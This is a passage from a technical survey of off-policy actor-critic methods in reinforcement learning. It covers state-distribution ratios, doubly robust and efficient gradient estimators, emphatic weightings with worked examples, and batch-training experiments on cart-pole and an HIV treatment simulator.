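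The behaviour policy never visits the absorbing state, so the balance condition cannot be applied directly. Liu and colleagues therefore replace each logged action, with a small probability $\epsilon$, with one the behaviour policy never takes, and send the rest of the episode to the absorbing state. The altered data are equivalent to data from a slightly more random behaviour policy whose probabilities the agent knows exactly.

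The construction handles actions that the behaviour policy can never take, but not actions that are possible and merely missing from a finite log. It treats an action with probability one in a million as covered, although 1,000 episodes will almost certainly not contain it. The construction also requires the behaviour policy's probabilities. These are available when the policy is a program, but would have to be estimated if the data came from a hospital's doctors.

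### What the theory guarantees

The algorithm uses estimates $\hat{w}$ and $\hat{Q}$ in place of the true functions, and the resulting error splits into two parts:

$$\hat{w}\hat{Q} - wQ = (\hat{w} - w)\,Q + \hat{w}\,(\hat{Q} - Q)$$

Let $\varepsilon_w$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ be the root-mean-square errors of the two estimates over the data. Let $V_{\max}$ bound the action values, $G_{\max}$ the gradient of the action probabilities, and let $\nu_{\min}$ be the smallest probability the behaviour policy gives any action. Write $\sigma_w^2$ for the second moment of the true $w$. The bias of the gradient is then at most

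$$\frac{G_{\max}}{\nu_{\min}}\left[\,\varepsilon_w V_{\max} + \varepsilon_Q\,(\sigma_w + \varepsilon_w)\,\right]$$

(The paper has $\sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \varepsilon_w^2}$ as the last factor, but its derivation omits a cross term. The difference is at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.) The bound contains no direct term for the distance between the state distributions, so the bias disappears if both estimates are exact. A large mismatch still does harm because it raises $\sigma_w$, which magnifies the effect of errors in the critic.

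The convergence theorem builds on this bound. After $K$ updates, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most $2V_{\max}/K$ plus a constant times the average over the updates of

$$\frac{G_{\max}^2}{\nu_{\min}^2}\left[\,\varepsilon_w^2 V_{\max}^2 + \varepsilon_Q^2\,(\sigma_w^2 + \varepsilon_w^2)\,\right]$$

If the errors are small on average, the algorithm spends most of its time near points where the true gradient is almost zero.

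The theorem assumes that the errors in $\hat{w}$ and $\hat{Q}$ are small. Liu and colleagues expect these errors to shrink during training but do not prove it. This is doubtful in batch training, because the log is finite and after enough updates the errors stop shrinking at a level set by the amount of data. The proof also omits sampling noise. It bounds the difference between the sampled gradient and the true one using only the errors in $\hat{w}$ and $\hat{Q}$, but a gradient computed from a random mini-batch varies even when both are exact. A complete bound would need another term for this noise, which large mini-batches or shrinking step sizes could control.

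The constants can be large too. If the agent redirects 1% of the data and two actions are missing in some state, $\nu_{\min}$ is at most 0.005. The bias bound then contains a factor of at least 200, and the convergence bound one of at least 40,000. These are worst cases, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that the method has the right target than as a prediction of how close it gets.

### When the estimated ratio is wrong

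An estimated ratio can also be wrong, and a badly fitted network might do more damage than no correction. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (Tang, Feng et al., 2019) raises this objection to the method in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, with which it shares several authors. It shows that the error in the estimated value is the average, over the logged data, of the error in $w$ times the expected reward. If the network cannot represent the true ratio, this error remains no matter how much data there is.

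They propose to combine the ratio with a learned value function $\hat{V}$:

$$\hat{J} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_0}[\hat{V}(s)] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\,\hat{w}(s)\,\rho(s,a)\left(r + \gamma \hat{V}(s') - \hat{V}(s)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the critic's prediction at the start states. The second uses the ratio to correct that prediction wherever the critic is inconsistent with the observed rewards. The remaining bias is the average product of the error in $\hat{w}$ and the critic's inconsistency in the same state, so it is zero if either $\hat{w}$ or the critic is exact. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust.

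The two-state chain shows the benefit of the correction. If every step in Y earns a reward of 1, the target policy's average discounted reward is 0.6, and the true values are 3 for X and 4.25 for Y.

| Estimate | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No state correction, $w = 1$ | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Ratio only, with $\hat{w}(X) = 0.75$ and $\hat{w}(Y) = 1.375$ | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Critic only, with $\hat{V}(X) = 3.2$ and $\hat{V}(Y) = 4.25$ | 0.64 | +0.04 |
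| Both combined | 0.592 | −0.008 |

The method multiplies the error in the ratio by the error in the critic, so the result is small when both errors are moderate but can be large when both estimates are poor. This is a risk in batch training because the ratio and the critic are both hardest to learn in states that rarely appear in the log.

### Efficient estimators of the gradient

OPPOSD's gradient is not doubly robust. Its bias bound adds the errors of its two estimates instead of multiplying them, so an error in either one can bias the gradient even if the other is perfect. Kallus and Uehara derived a lower bound on the error that any well-behaved gradient estimator can achieve with large samples, then found an estimator that attains it. For a log of $n$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the mean squared error at the bound is of order $H^4/n$.

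Their algorithm, EOPPG, reaches the bound by learning four functions: the action values, the ratio of state-action visits, and the gradients of both with respect to $\theta$. It fits these functions on one part of the data, averages the gradient formula over the rest, then repeats this with the parts rotated. Errors in the four functions affect the gradient estimate only as products, so the estimate reaches the bound even if those errors shrink only slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

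The gradient remains consistent, meaning that it converges to the right answer as data accumulates, if any of three pairs is right:

- the ratio and its gradient;
- the action values and their gradient;
- the ratio and the action values.

If both gradient functions are set to zero, the estimator essentially becomes OPPOSD's formula, which requires both the ratio and the action values to be correct. If the ratio and its gradient are set to zero instead, the estimator becomes the gradient of the value at the start states, which Bai and colleagues compute by differentiating a critic that takes the policy as input.

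The gain comes from the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant about the past. Kallus and Uehara prove that, under mild conditions, the lower bound itself grows exponentially with episode length if the next state can depend on the whole history. A state ratio helps by pooling different histories that lead to the same state, which is valid only if the future has the same distribution after each of them. This condition can fail when the state is a patient record that omits an earlier treatment.

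Kallus and Uehara tested EOPPG on a problem with a one-dimensional state and 50 steps. EOPPG had lower error than two estimators built on products of ratios, and it still converged when they deliberately corrupted one pair of the four functions. They did not resolve how to learn the two gradient functions in large problems. Each of these functions has one output per policy parameter.

### Newer ratio estimators

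Much of the recent work belongs to the DICE (distribution correction estimation) family of methods, which estimate a single ratio for state-action pairs, $d^\pi(s,a)/d^\mu(s,a)$, equal to $w(s)\,\rho(s,a)$. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) describes their common principle, which is again to enforce the balance of flows into each state-action pair. The ratio is the only unknown, so these methods do not need the behaviour policy's action probabilities. The data can also come from many sources, since *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the ratio relative to the time-averaged distribution of a pool of trajectories.

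Some methods work with the two factors separately. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers the state ratio for a given action correction by optimising an additional function, and sets the ratio to zero where the formula would make it negative. (The "semi-gradient" in the title refers to a shortcut in training a value function, not to Off-PAC's update.) *Average-DICE* (2025) trains a network to predict the discounted product of action ratios along a path, given the state, with a penalty that keeps the resulting distribution adding up to 1. The regression averages over paths and needs no test functions, but the variance of its training targets grows exponentially with path length, so long episodes require a lot of averaging.

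Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) explain in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* that the guarantees of the earlier methods generally require a class of test functions rich enough to expose the error of every candidate ratio, a condition they consider quite restrictive. Their method, FORE, uses the balance condition as an update rule. It starts with a ratio of 1, inserts it into the right-hand side of the condition, takes the result as the new ratio, and repeats.

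In the two-state chain, the first round gives $w(X) = 0.733$ and $w(Y) = 1.4$, the second 0.68 and 1.48, and the third 0.669 and 1.496. The error falls by a factor of five each time. In general, van der Laan and Kallus prove that each round reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. In large problems, FORE fits each new ratio with an ordinary learned model, choosing the closest fit in KL divergence so that fitting does not undo the progress. The main condition is that the model can represent the true ratio. This is weaker than what the contest with test functions requires, but Tang and colleagues' objection still applies, because a model that cannot represent the ratio leaves a bias.

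FORE also needs the log to cover the target policy, and its main guarantee requires a positive ratio wherever there is data. For incomplete logs, van der Laan and Kallus count only the visits that the target policy makes before it first reaches an uncovered state-action pair. A learned classifier identifies these pairs. With non-negative rewards, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value, for the same reason as the absorbing state of Liu and colleagues. The share of visits counted also indicates how much of the policy the log can support. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses a simpler rule for a similar purpose, setting the ratio to zero wherever the data has no weight.

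These guarantees hold for a fixed target policy. An actor-critic method changes the policy at every step and has to re-estimate the ratio each time, so errors in successive estimates can lead the policy towards states where the estimated ratio is wrong. The finite-sample bound for FORE does not cover this interaction.

### Limiting the shift instead

An agent could also keep the bias small by staying close to the states in its data. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift* (Islam, Teru and colleagues, 2019) subtracts a penalty from the objective, the KL divergence between the behaviour policy's state distribution and the target policy's. This limits the bias more directly than TRPO's limit on changes in action probabilities, because policies that differ in one action in a hundred can visit very different states, as the path example in the previous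 section showed.

The penalty must be differentiable with respect to $\theta$. Islam and colleagues have the policy network output features of each state along with its action, and fit a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can estimate how likely an input is, to those features. The gradient runs from the density estimate back through the features into the policy's parameters. This is a rough substitute for the true gradient, which runs through the environment because a change in behaviour alters which states come next. The network could in principle reduce the penalty by changing its features without changing which states the agent visits.

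Islam and colleagues estimate the target policy's state distribution from the most recent experience, which the current policy collects with some added noise. An agent with a fixed batch has no such experience, so the method as they describe it suits replay buffers better than batch training. A constraint also limits what the agent can gain, because a policy that has to stay near the logged states cannot learn to spend its time in better states that are rare in the log. Correcting with a state ratio lets the policy learn to do so, but the estimated ratio is least certain in those rare states.

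## Correcting the gradient with emphatic weightings

Weighting the logged data by the state ratio makes its state distribution match the target policy's. Imani and colleagues instead derived the state weights that turn the semi-gradient into the exact gradient of the excursions objective.

### Deriving the weights

Give each state a number $i(s) \ge 0$, called its interest, that sets how much the policy's value there counts. The objective is then

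$$J_\mu(\theta) = \sum_s d^\mu(s)\, i(s)\, V^\pi(s)$$

This is the excursions objective when the interest is 1 everywhere. The factors $d^\mu(s)\,i(s)$ do not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of $V^\pi$. Each of these gradients equals the local gradient plus $\gamma$ times the average gradient of $V^\pi$ at the next state, by the recursion used to prove the policy gradient theorem.

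It helps to write the recursion for all states at once. Let $\dot{V}$ be a matrix whose rows are the gradients of $V^\pi$, one row per state, and let $G$ hold the local gradients in the same way. Let $P_\gamma$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, each multiplied by $\gamma$. Then

$$\dot{V} = G + P_\gamma \dot{V} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \dot{V} = (I - P_\gamma)^{-1} G = G + P_\gamma G + P_\gamma^2 G + \dots$$

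Now let $\mathbf{i}$ be the vector with entries $d^\mu(s)\,i(s)$. The gradient of the objective is $\mathbf{i}^\top (I - P_\gamma)^{-1} G$, and everything to the left of $G$ is a row of numbers, one per state. These are the emphatic weights $m$:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\mu = \sum_s m(s)\, g(s), \qquad \mathbf{m}^\top = \mathbf{i}^\top (I - P_\gamma)^{-1}$$

Multiplying both sides by $(I - P_\gamma)$ and transposing gives $\mathbf{m} = \mathbf{i} + P_\gamma^\top \mathbf{m}$, or, for a single state,

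$$m(s') = d^\mu(s')\, i(s') + \gamma \sum_s P^\pi(s'|s)\, m(s)$$

The value equation relates a state to the states that follow it, whereas this one, because of the transpose, relates a state to the states that precede it. A state's weight is its weight in the data plus the discounted weight of the states that lead into it under the target policy. So $m(s)$ is the discounted number of visits that $\pi$ would make to $s$ if it started from states drawn from the log. The result is the ordinary policy gradient theorem with those states as the starting points. Keeping only the first term of the series, $G$, gives the semi-gradient.

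The theorem holds for any differentiable policy, with or without aliased states. Imani and colleagues also proved a version for deterministic policies, and Graves and colleagues extended the theorem to objectives with an entropy bonus.

### The three-state problem with the right weights

In the three-state problem, the data weights are 0.5 for $s_0$, 0.125 for $s_1$ and 0.375 for $s_2$, and the target policy takes $a_0$ in $s_0$ with probability 0.9. The discount is 1 within an episode and 0 on the step that ends it, so no weight leaks from one episode into the next. Nothing therefore leads into $s_0$, and its weight stays at 0.5. The other two are

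$$m(s_1) = 0.125 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.575, \qquad m(s_2) = 0.375 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.425$$

With a gain of 2 per visit to $s_1$ and a loss of 1 per visit to $s_2$, the derivative is $0.575 \times 2 - 0.425 = 1.15 - 0.425 = 0.725$. This is the true slope of the excursions objective, whereas the semi-gradient was −0.125. Emphatic weighting gives $s_1$ a large weight because the target policy usually goes there from $s_0$, even though the behaviour policy seldom does.

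### Choosing which states matter

Even the exact gradient of the excursions objective can point the wrong way for an agent that will run its policy from the start state. In the two-room example with aliased rooms, where $\mu$ goes left half the time, the data weights are 1 for the start state and 0.45 for each room. The emphatic weights are $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.17$ for A and $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.63$ for B. The derivative is $1.17 - 2 \times 0.63 = -0.09$, which has the wrong sign for the on-policy objective.

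Setting the interest function to 1 in the start state and 0 in both rooms fixes this. The weights become 0.72 and 0.18, the target policy's own discounted visits, and the derivative becomes 0.36, matching the on-policy gradient. In general, if all the interest is on the start states, $m(s)/d^\mu(s)$ is proportional to the state ratio $w(s)$, so emphatic weighting and state-ratio correction are two ways of estimating the same quantity.

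When there are several start states, the right interest is $d_0(s)/d^\mu(s)$, where $d_0$ is the distribution of start states. The agent usually knows neither distribution, but Graves and colleagues showed that it can instead set the interest to 1 on the first step of each episode and to 0 on every other step. Averaged over all visits to a state, this interest is the fraction of those visits that begin an episode, which is proportional to $d_0(s)/d^\mu(s)$.

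An agent that learns options can instead place its interest on the states where it would switch into each one.

### Estimating the weights along the way

Imani and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called ACE, for actor-critic with emphatic weightings (the ensemble method of the same name is unrelated). It estimates the weights with a running total called the follow-on trace, which Sutton, Mahmood and White had introduced in 2016 for learning values. At each step the agent computes

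$$F_t = i_t + \gamma_t\,\rho_{t-1} F_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = (1-\eta)\, i_t + \eta F_t$$

and then updates the policy by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \rho_t\, M_t\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the discount on the transition into the current state, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $\delta_t$ is the critic's estimate of how much better the action was than average. The only change from Off-PAC is the factor $M_t$.

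In the three-state problem, an episode begins with $F = 1$. If the behaviour policy takes $a_0$, the action ratio is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and the trace in $s_1$ is $1 + 3.6 = 4.6$. If it takes $a_1$, the ratio is 0.1/0.75 ≈ 0.133, and the trace in $s_2$ is 1.133. Multiplying each trace by the state's share of the data gives the exact weights, $0.125 \times 4.6 = 0.575$ and $0.375 \times 1.133 = 0.425$. When many paths lead to a state, the trace varies between visits, but for a fixed target policy its long-run average in each state is $m(s)/d^\mu(s)$. The update is therefore unbiased when $\eta = 1$ and the estimates of $\delta_t$ are accurate.

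The parameter $\eta$, written $\lambda_a$ in the 2018 paper, controls how much of the trace the agent uses. With $\eta = 0$ and an interest of 1 everywhere, $M_t$ is always 1 and ACE reduces to Off-PAC. With $\eta = 1$, ACE follows the full gradient. Intermediate values add some bias but reduce noise compared with $\eta = 1$.

### How much emphasis is enough

Imani and colleagues tried five values of $\eta$ on the three-state problem, using exact action values and starting from a policy with equal action probabilities. They tuned the step size separately for each $\eta$ and averaged over 30 runs. The table compares the outcomes with the derivative in the aliased states at the near-optimal policy, which takes $a_0$ in $s_0$ with probability 0.9.

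| $\eta$ | Derivative at the near-optimal policy | Result of training from equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.125 | Prefers $a_1$ in the aliased states |
| 0.25 | 0.0875 | Prefers $a_0$, but falls short of the optimum |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Reaches the optimum |
| 0.75 | 0.5125 | Reaches the optimum |
| 1 | 0.725 | Reaches the optimum |

The run with $\eta = 0.25$ was probably slow rather than stuck. The derivative in the aliased states is $-0.125 + 0.5\,\eta\,(3u - 1)$, where $u$ is the target policy's probability of $a_0$ in $s_0$. With $\eta = 0.25$, the derivative is negative until $u$ passes 2/3, so the agent first has to learn to go to $s_1$. After that, the derivative is positive, which is the correct sign, but small.

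Larger values of $\eta$ needed small, carefully tuned step sizes, while the semi-gradient performed steadily but poorly at large step sizes. Partial emphasis also came close to the optimum when the agent had to learn its critic.

These results favour a moderate $\eta$, but the best value depends on the problem. The suggested value in the 2018 pseudocode is 0.9, while Graves and colleagues suggest 0.1 and report that small values like this often perform best. In the three-state problem, 0.1 is too small, because even if the target policy always goes to $s_1$, the derivative is $-0.125 + 0.1 = -0.025$ and the agent still moves towards the wrong action.

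### Noisy and outdated traces

Unrolling the trace shows where its noise comes from:

$$F_t = i_t + \gamma\rho_{t-1}\, i_{t-1} + \gamma^2 \rho_{t-1}\rho_{t-2}\, i_{t-2} + \dots$$

These are the same products of action ratios that make full importance sampling impractical. The discount dampens them, but often not enough. Suppose the interest is 1 everywhere and the ratios are independent with a second moment of 1.1, as in the example of the agent that steps around a circle. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the trace averages 20 and has a standard deviation of about 70. The trace's variance stays finite only if $\gamma^2$ times the second moment is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that value is about 1.08, so the variance grows without limit.

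The variance of the product of importance ratios grows as learning moves the target policy away from the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy takes $a_0$ with probability 0.25 and the target policy takes both actions with equal probability, the mismatch is mild, and the product of five ratios has a second moment of about 4. Once the target policy takes $a_0$ with probability 0.9, the second moment is about 360.

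The trace also becomes outdated, because each ratio in it comes from the policy at the time of that step, and the policy has changed since. In a long episode, the trace mixes ratios from many old policies, so it is no longer unbiased for the current one. A small step size limits this bias, because the policy changes little while the discount shrinks the influence of the old ratios.

To test the effect of these errors, Imani and colleagues lengthened the three-state problem to 11 states by adding two chains of states before the aliased pair. The actor again used exact values. More emphasis still helped, but even with $\eta = 1$, ACE performed well below an otherwise identical agent that received the exact emphatic weights at every step. When Graves and colleagues repeated the experiment, performance was also much more variable for any $\eta$ above 0. So although the emphatic weights are correct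 in theory, the trace estimates them poorly over long episodes.

### Learning the weights with a second critic

The trace is a single number, with no memory of what it was when the agent last visited the same state. Graves and colleagues replace it with a learned function $f(s)$ that estimates $m(s)/d^\mu(s)$. For each logged transition from $s$ to $s'$, the agent moves $f(s')$ towards

$$i(s') + \gamma\,\rho(s,a)\, f(s)$$

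Training $f$ resembles training a critic, except that the estimate for a state depends on the state before it. Each update uses only one action ratio, and $f$ averages over all the ways of reaching a state. The agent can also train $f$ on stored transitions in any order, which is not possible with the trace.

Using $f$ introduces bias when it cannot fit the true weights. If $f$ had to give the same value in every state, the agent would follow the semi-gradient again. Graves and colleagues criticise state-ratio estimates for being sensitive to the choice of function, but their own method has the same weakness. With interest only on the start states, the target above is the balance condition for the state ratio, up to a constant.

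Training $f$ this way can also diverge, as off-policy value learning can. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a more stable way to learn the weights, called gradient emphasis learning, in *Provably Convergent Two-Timescale Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Function Approximation*. It minimises an explicit error in the backward equation, with a small penalty on large parameters, and provably tracks the weights while the policy changes slowly. Their actor-critic algorithm, COF-PAC, combines this with a critic trained in a similar way. They proved that it keeps returning to policies where the true gradient is no larger than the bias caused by the two estimates. The policy can be nonlinear, but both estimates must be linear in fixed features.

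This was the first convergence proof for an off-policy actor-critic with function approximation that did not assume, for example, that the critic converges. If the features are poor, the bias may be large, so the proof guarantees little.

On variants of a seven-state problem known for making off-policy learning diverge, the learned weights were more accurate and less noisy than the trace, even with aliased features. But when the target policy always took an action that the behaviour policy chose one time in seven, neither approach made visible progress at learning values. COF-PAC learned a simulated reaching task from random behaviour faster than ACE.

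### Tests on three control tasks

Graves and colleagues compared the trace and the learned weights with Off-PAC on three tasks. They also included ACE-ideal, an impractical version that recomputes every ratio in the trace with the current policy, to separate the effect of outdated ratios from that of noise. They ran each emphatic agent with $\eta = 1$ in two versions, one with an interest of 1 everywhere and one with interest only at the start of episodes. All agents learned from a fixed behaviour policy, and they tested each agent with two kinds of critic.

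| Task | Behaviour policy | Data per run | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle World: cross a plane and avoid costly puddles | North and east 45% each, south and west 5% each | 100,000 steps | 100 |
| Mountain Car: drive an underpowered car out of a valley | Uniformly random | 100,000 steps | 30 |
| Virtual Office: find the reward in one of two identical-looking rooms | East 40%, south 30%, north 20%, west 10% | 200,000 steps | 100 |

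In Puddle World, ACE with learned weights did at least as well as every other method under both the on-policy and the excursions objectives, although it diverged at some step sizes with one of the critics. Recomputing the ratios made a significant difference only under the excursions objective. This suggests that noise did more harm than outdated ratios, at least in this task.

In Mountain Car, the learned weights led to faster learning and better final policies than the trace. Placing interest only on the start states worked badly, even though it targets the on-policy objective. A random policy rarely gets out of the valley, so episodes are extremely long. The discount of 0.95 reduces the weight by a factor of nearly 30,000 over 200 steps, so most updates become negligible. Learning $f$ let the agent improve in some cases where the trace allowed almost no progress.

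The Virtual Office is designed to mislead the semi-gradient. The agent sees only a 3-by-3 patch of squares. The north corner of the north-east room gives a reward of 1, and the south corner of the south-east room gives 0.5. The behaviour policy favours the south-east room, so the smaller reward gets too much weight in the logged data. Start-state interest did at least as well as uniform interest for every critic and objective. With the better critic, however, Off-PAC learned fastest at first under the on-policy objective, and its final policy was about as good as those of agents with learned weights.

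Across all these tests, ACE with learned weights matched or beat Off-PAC and was less sensitive to the actor's step size. These results are good evidence that the correction is safe on small problems, but weaker evidence that it is necessary, since Off-PAC did about as well even on a task designed to expose its weakness. A grid search chose every agent's settings by running its learned policies in the environment, which is impossible when only a log is available.

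### Shifting the objective towards the target policy

Emphatic weights with uniform interest keep the behaviour policy's states as starting points. For endless tasks, which have no start state to return to, Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson (2019), in *Generalized Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, proposed moving those starting points gradually towards the target policy's own long-run states. Imagine an agent that follows $\pi$ with probability $\hat\gamma$ at each step and otherwise jumps back to a state drawn from $d^\mu$. Let $d_{\hat\gamma}(s)$ be its long-run share of time in each state. The counterfactual objective is

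$$J_{\hat\gamma}(\theta) = \sum_s d_{\hat\gamma}(s)\, i(s)\, V^\pi(s)$$

This is the excursions objective when $\hat\gamma = 0$. When $\hat\gamma = 1$, it averages the policy's value over the states that the policy itself visits in the long run.

The gradient now has two parts, because $d_{\hat\gamma}$ also depends on $\theta$. The first is the emphatic gradient, with the ratio $d_{\hat\gamma}(s)/d^\mu(s)$ included in the interest. The second accounts for how a change in the policy shifts $d_{\hat\gamma}$, and needs a second trace with one entry per policy parameter. The algorithm, Geoff-PAC, learns the ratio with a backward update like the one for $f$ and adds the two parts together.

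Changing the objective can change which policy is learned. In a small example, the agent chooses in one state between a short loop and a longer loop that passes through the most valuable state. With a discount of 0.6, the excursions objective favours the short loop, while the long-run average reward favours the longer one. ACE learned the short loop and Geoff-PAC, with $\hat\gamma = 0.9$, learned the longer one. The objectives disagree because a heavily discounted value is a poor guide to reward in a continuing task. Aliased states play no part, since the policy is tabular.

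Zhang and colleagues then tested Geoff-PAC on five simulated robots, with data from a uniformly random policy. Over 10 runs it clearly beat Off-PAC and ACE on three of the robots and roughly tied on the other two. This was the first success of an emphatic method on standard deep reinforcement learning benchmarks. We learn little about ACE from the comparison, however, because after tuning on one robot they set its parameter to 0 for all five, which with uniform interest makes it the same as Off-PAC. They also chose $\hat\gamma = 0.2$, so the imagined agent takes only a quarter of a step under $\pi$, on average, between jumps back to the data. A modest shift in the state weights was apparently enough to help. To keep training stable, they clipped both the action ratios and the learned state ratios at 2.

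### Emphasis in larger agents

Most later work applies emphasis to the critic, where it stabilises value learning from off-policy data. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that directly adapting the original method worked poorly in deep networks that learn from several steps of reward. New traces designed for this kind of learning, including versions for actor-critic agents, improved scores on Atari games. *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL* (2021) replaces the trace with a learned function of the state, so that agents can use emphasis with replayed data. It analyses the method theoretically and tests it on Atari games, whereas earlier tests of emphasis learned for value estimation had used only small diagnostic problems.

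A recent example of emphasis in the actor comes from inventory control. Li, Cheng and Han (2026), in *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control*, train separate behaviour and target policies to order stock from a slow supplier and a fast, expensive one. They learn two sets of emphatic weights, one for improving the target policy from its own estimated advantages and one for transferring useful habits from the behaviour policy. Each set is rescaled as

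$$w(s) = 1 + \frac{M(s) - \text{mean}(M)}{\text{root mean square}(M)}$$

This keeps the weights positive with an average of 1 and limits how much a few very large weights can dominate an update. The agent recovered from many poor initial policies, and no training run from scratch ended in a performance collapse. Li and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to planning guidance reaching the target policy through the behaviour policy, so the results do not isolate the effect of the emphatic weights.

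## Experiments on agents trained from a fixed batch

The emphatic agents learned from a continuing stream of experience, even when the behaviour policy never changed. Liu and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the agent learned from a fixed log without further access to the environment. They compared OPPOSD, which multiplies each actor update by an estimated state ratio, with Off-PAC, which omits the ratio.

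### Cart-pole and HIV treatment

The comparison used two simulators. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In the HIV simulator, it decides every five days whether to give a patient each of two types of drug. The reward rises with the number of immune cells that attack the virus and falls slightly with each drug used, so a good policy has to interrupt treatment at the right times.

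| | Cart-pole | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and velocity of cart and pole | Six measurements of cells and virus |
| Actions | 2 | 4 |
| Behaviour policy | Uniformly random | 70% a partly trained policy, 30% random |
| Log | 500 episodes of 200 steps | 1,000 episodes of 200 steps |
| Behaviour policy's score | 22 (the optimum is 200) | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.98 |

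A purely random policy would rarely reach rewarding states in the HIV simulator, so Liu and colleagues trained an agent on-policy until it was reasonable but far from optimal, then mixed in random actions.

The cart-pole log contains many of the states that matter, but in the wrong proportions. A good policy keeps the cart and pole within a small region, and the random policy passes through much of that region before the pole falls. The random policy almost never follows a good rule for a whole episode, because it agrees with any fixed rule half the time and so would follow one to the end in only one episode in $2^{200}$. The HIV log is probably worse, because Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely to cover the states that a good treatment policy would reach.

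Liu and colleagues kept the two methods as similar as possible. Off-PAC received the same warm start, learned its critic the same way, and also updated its critic several times per actor update. Each method ran ten times, with a new log and random seed for each run, but within a run both methods learned from the same log. After every 100 actor updates, the researchers ran the current policy for 20 episodes to measure its true score.

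OPPOSD improved substantially on the behaviour policy in both simulators and consistently finished ahead of Off-PAC. In the HIV simulator, Off-PAC barely improved on the behaviour policy. The curves started close together, most visibly in cart-pole, and then separated quickly.

The bias formula predicts this pattern. Both actors start as copies of the behaviour policy, so the two updates are nearly the same until the actors begin to visit different states.

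The shift in cart-pole is large, partly because of how Liu and colleagues prepared the data. When a pole fell early, they extended the episode to 200 steps by repeating the last state. The average score was 22, so about 89% of the logged steps are copies of a final state. A policy that balances for all 200 steps never visits those states, so its state ratio is 0 there and averages about 9 over the other states.

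Actions have no effect in the copied states, so the true local gradient there is zero and cannot turn the update in the wrong direction. These states can still add noise through an imperfect critic, so some of OPPOSD's advantage in cart-pole may come from ignoring useless data rather than from handling trade-offs between states correctly.

In both simulators, the agent also observes the full state, so no two states are strictly aliased. A large enough network, trained for long enough, might have learned the right action everywhere with either set of weights. These actors were small, with one hidden layer of 32 units for cart-pole and three of 16 for HIV. The experiments show that wrong state weights can do harm without strict aliasing, at least for small networks and limited training, but it is unclear whether this holds for large networks.

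It is also unclear how well the hyperparameters suited Off-PAC. Liu and colleagues list one set for each simulator, and the best step size for OPPOSD may not be the best for Off-PAC.

In the HIV simulator, two variants of OPPOSD with different discounting did not differ significantly from the original. One learned an undiscounted ratio, and the other learned the discounted ratio but sampled the log without discounting.

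### Choosing a policy without running it

Liu and colleagues used the simulator to find out which policies were good. A hospital could not do this, because batch training is meant to avoid testing poor policies on patients. So the researchers also asked whether they could identify the best policy from a training run using only the log.

They saved policies during OPPOSD training and estimated the value of each from logged data, using the state-ratio estimator from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. The correlation between estimated and true values was 0.80, and it was 0.71 when they repeated the whole procedure with a second dataset from the same behaviour policy.

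The estimates are useful, but they explain only about 64% and 50% of the variation in true value. A training run contains both poor and good policies, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Picking the best of several good policies is harder, and a correlation does not show how often the estimator would do so. It also does not show whether the estimates are too high overall, which matters when deciding whether to replace the existing policy.

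### The comparison with SAC and ACER

OPPOSD also outperformed ACER and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer and rewards the policy for staying random. These comparisons are much weaker evidence for the state correction, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. SAC was designed for continuous actions, so Liu and colleagues had to derive a version for the discrete actions in their simulators.

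SAC and ACER normally collect new data with the current policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such algorithms may benefit greatly from this data, and suggest that the state correction could be added to them.

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that SAC and DDPG can fail disastrously without new data because their value estimates can become badly wrong and lead the policy to states outside the dataset. SAC may therefore have lost because of its critic, not its state weights. Liu and colleagues left a detailed comparison with value-based methods to future work.

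### Actions that the critic overvalues

This critic failure is the other main reason why batch training goes wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, in work published in 2019, named it extrapolation error. In SAC, DDPG and many related methods, the critic learns the value of a logged action from the target

$$r + \gamma\, \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take in the next state. If the log contains nothing like $a'$ in that state, no data constrain $\hat{Q}(s',a')$ and the network extrapolates. Some of the extrapolated values will be too high. The actor shifts towards those actions, and later critic updates spread the error to earlier states. An agent that could collect new data would try the action and discover the mistake.

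Suppose the policy in the two-room example can tell the rooms apart, but the log never contains a press of the down button in room A. That press is worth 0, but the critic's estimate happens to be 2.5. The agent learns to press down in A and values going left at 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. Going right is worth at most 1.8, so the agent goes left, presses down and earns nothing.

Correcting the state weights cannot prevent this, because the local gradient in A itself points the wrong way. The correction can even speed up the wrong update, because the state ratio of A rises as the agent goes left more often. State-weighting bias, by contrast, occurs even with a perfect critic and a log that contains every action.

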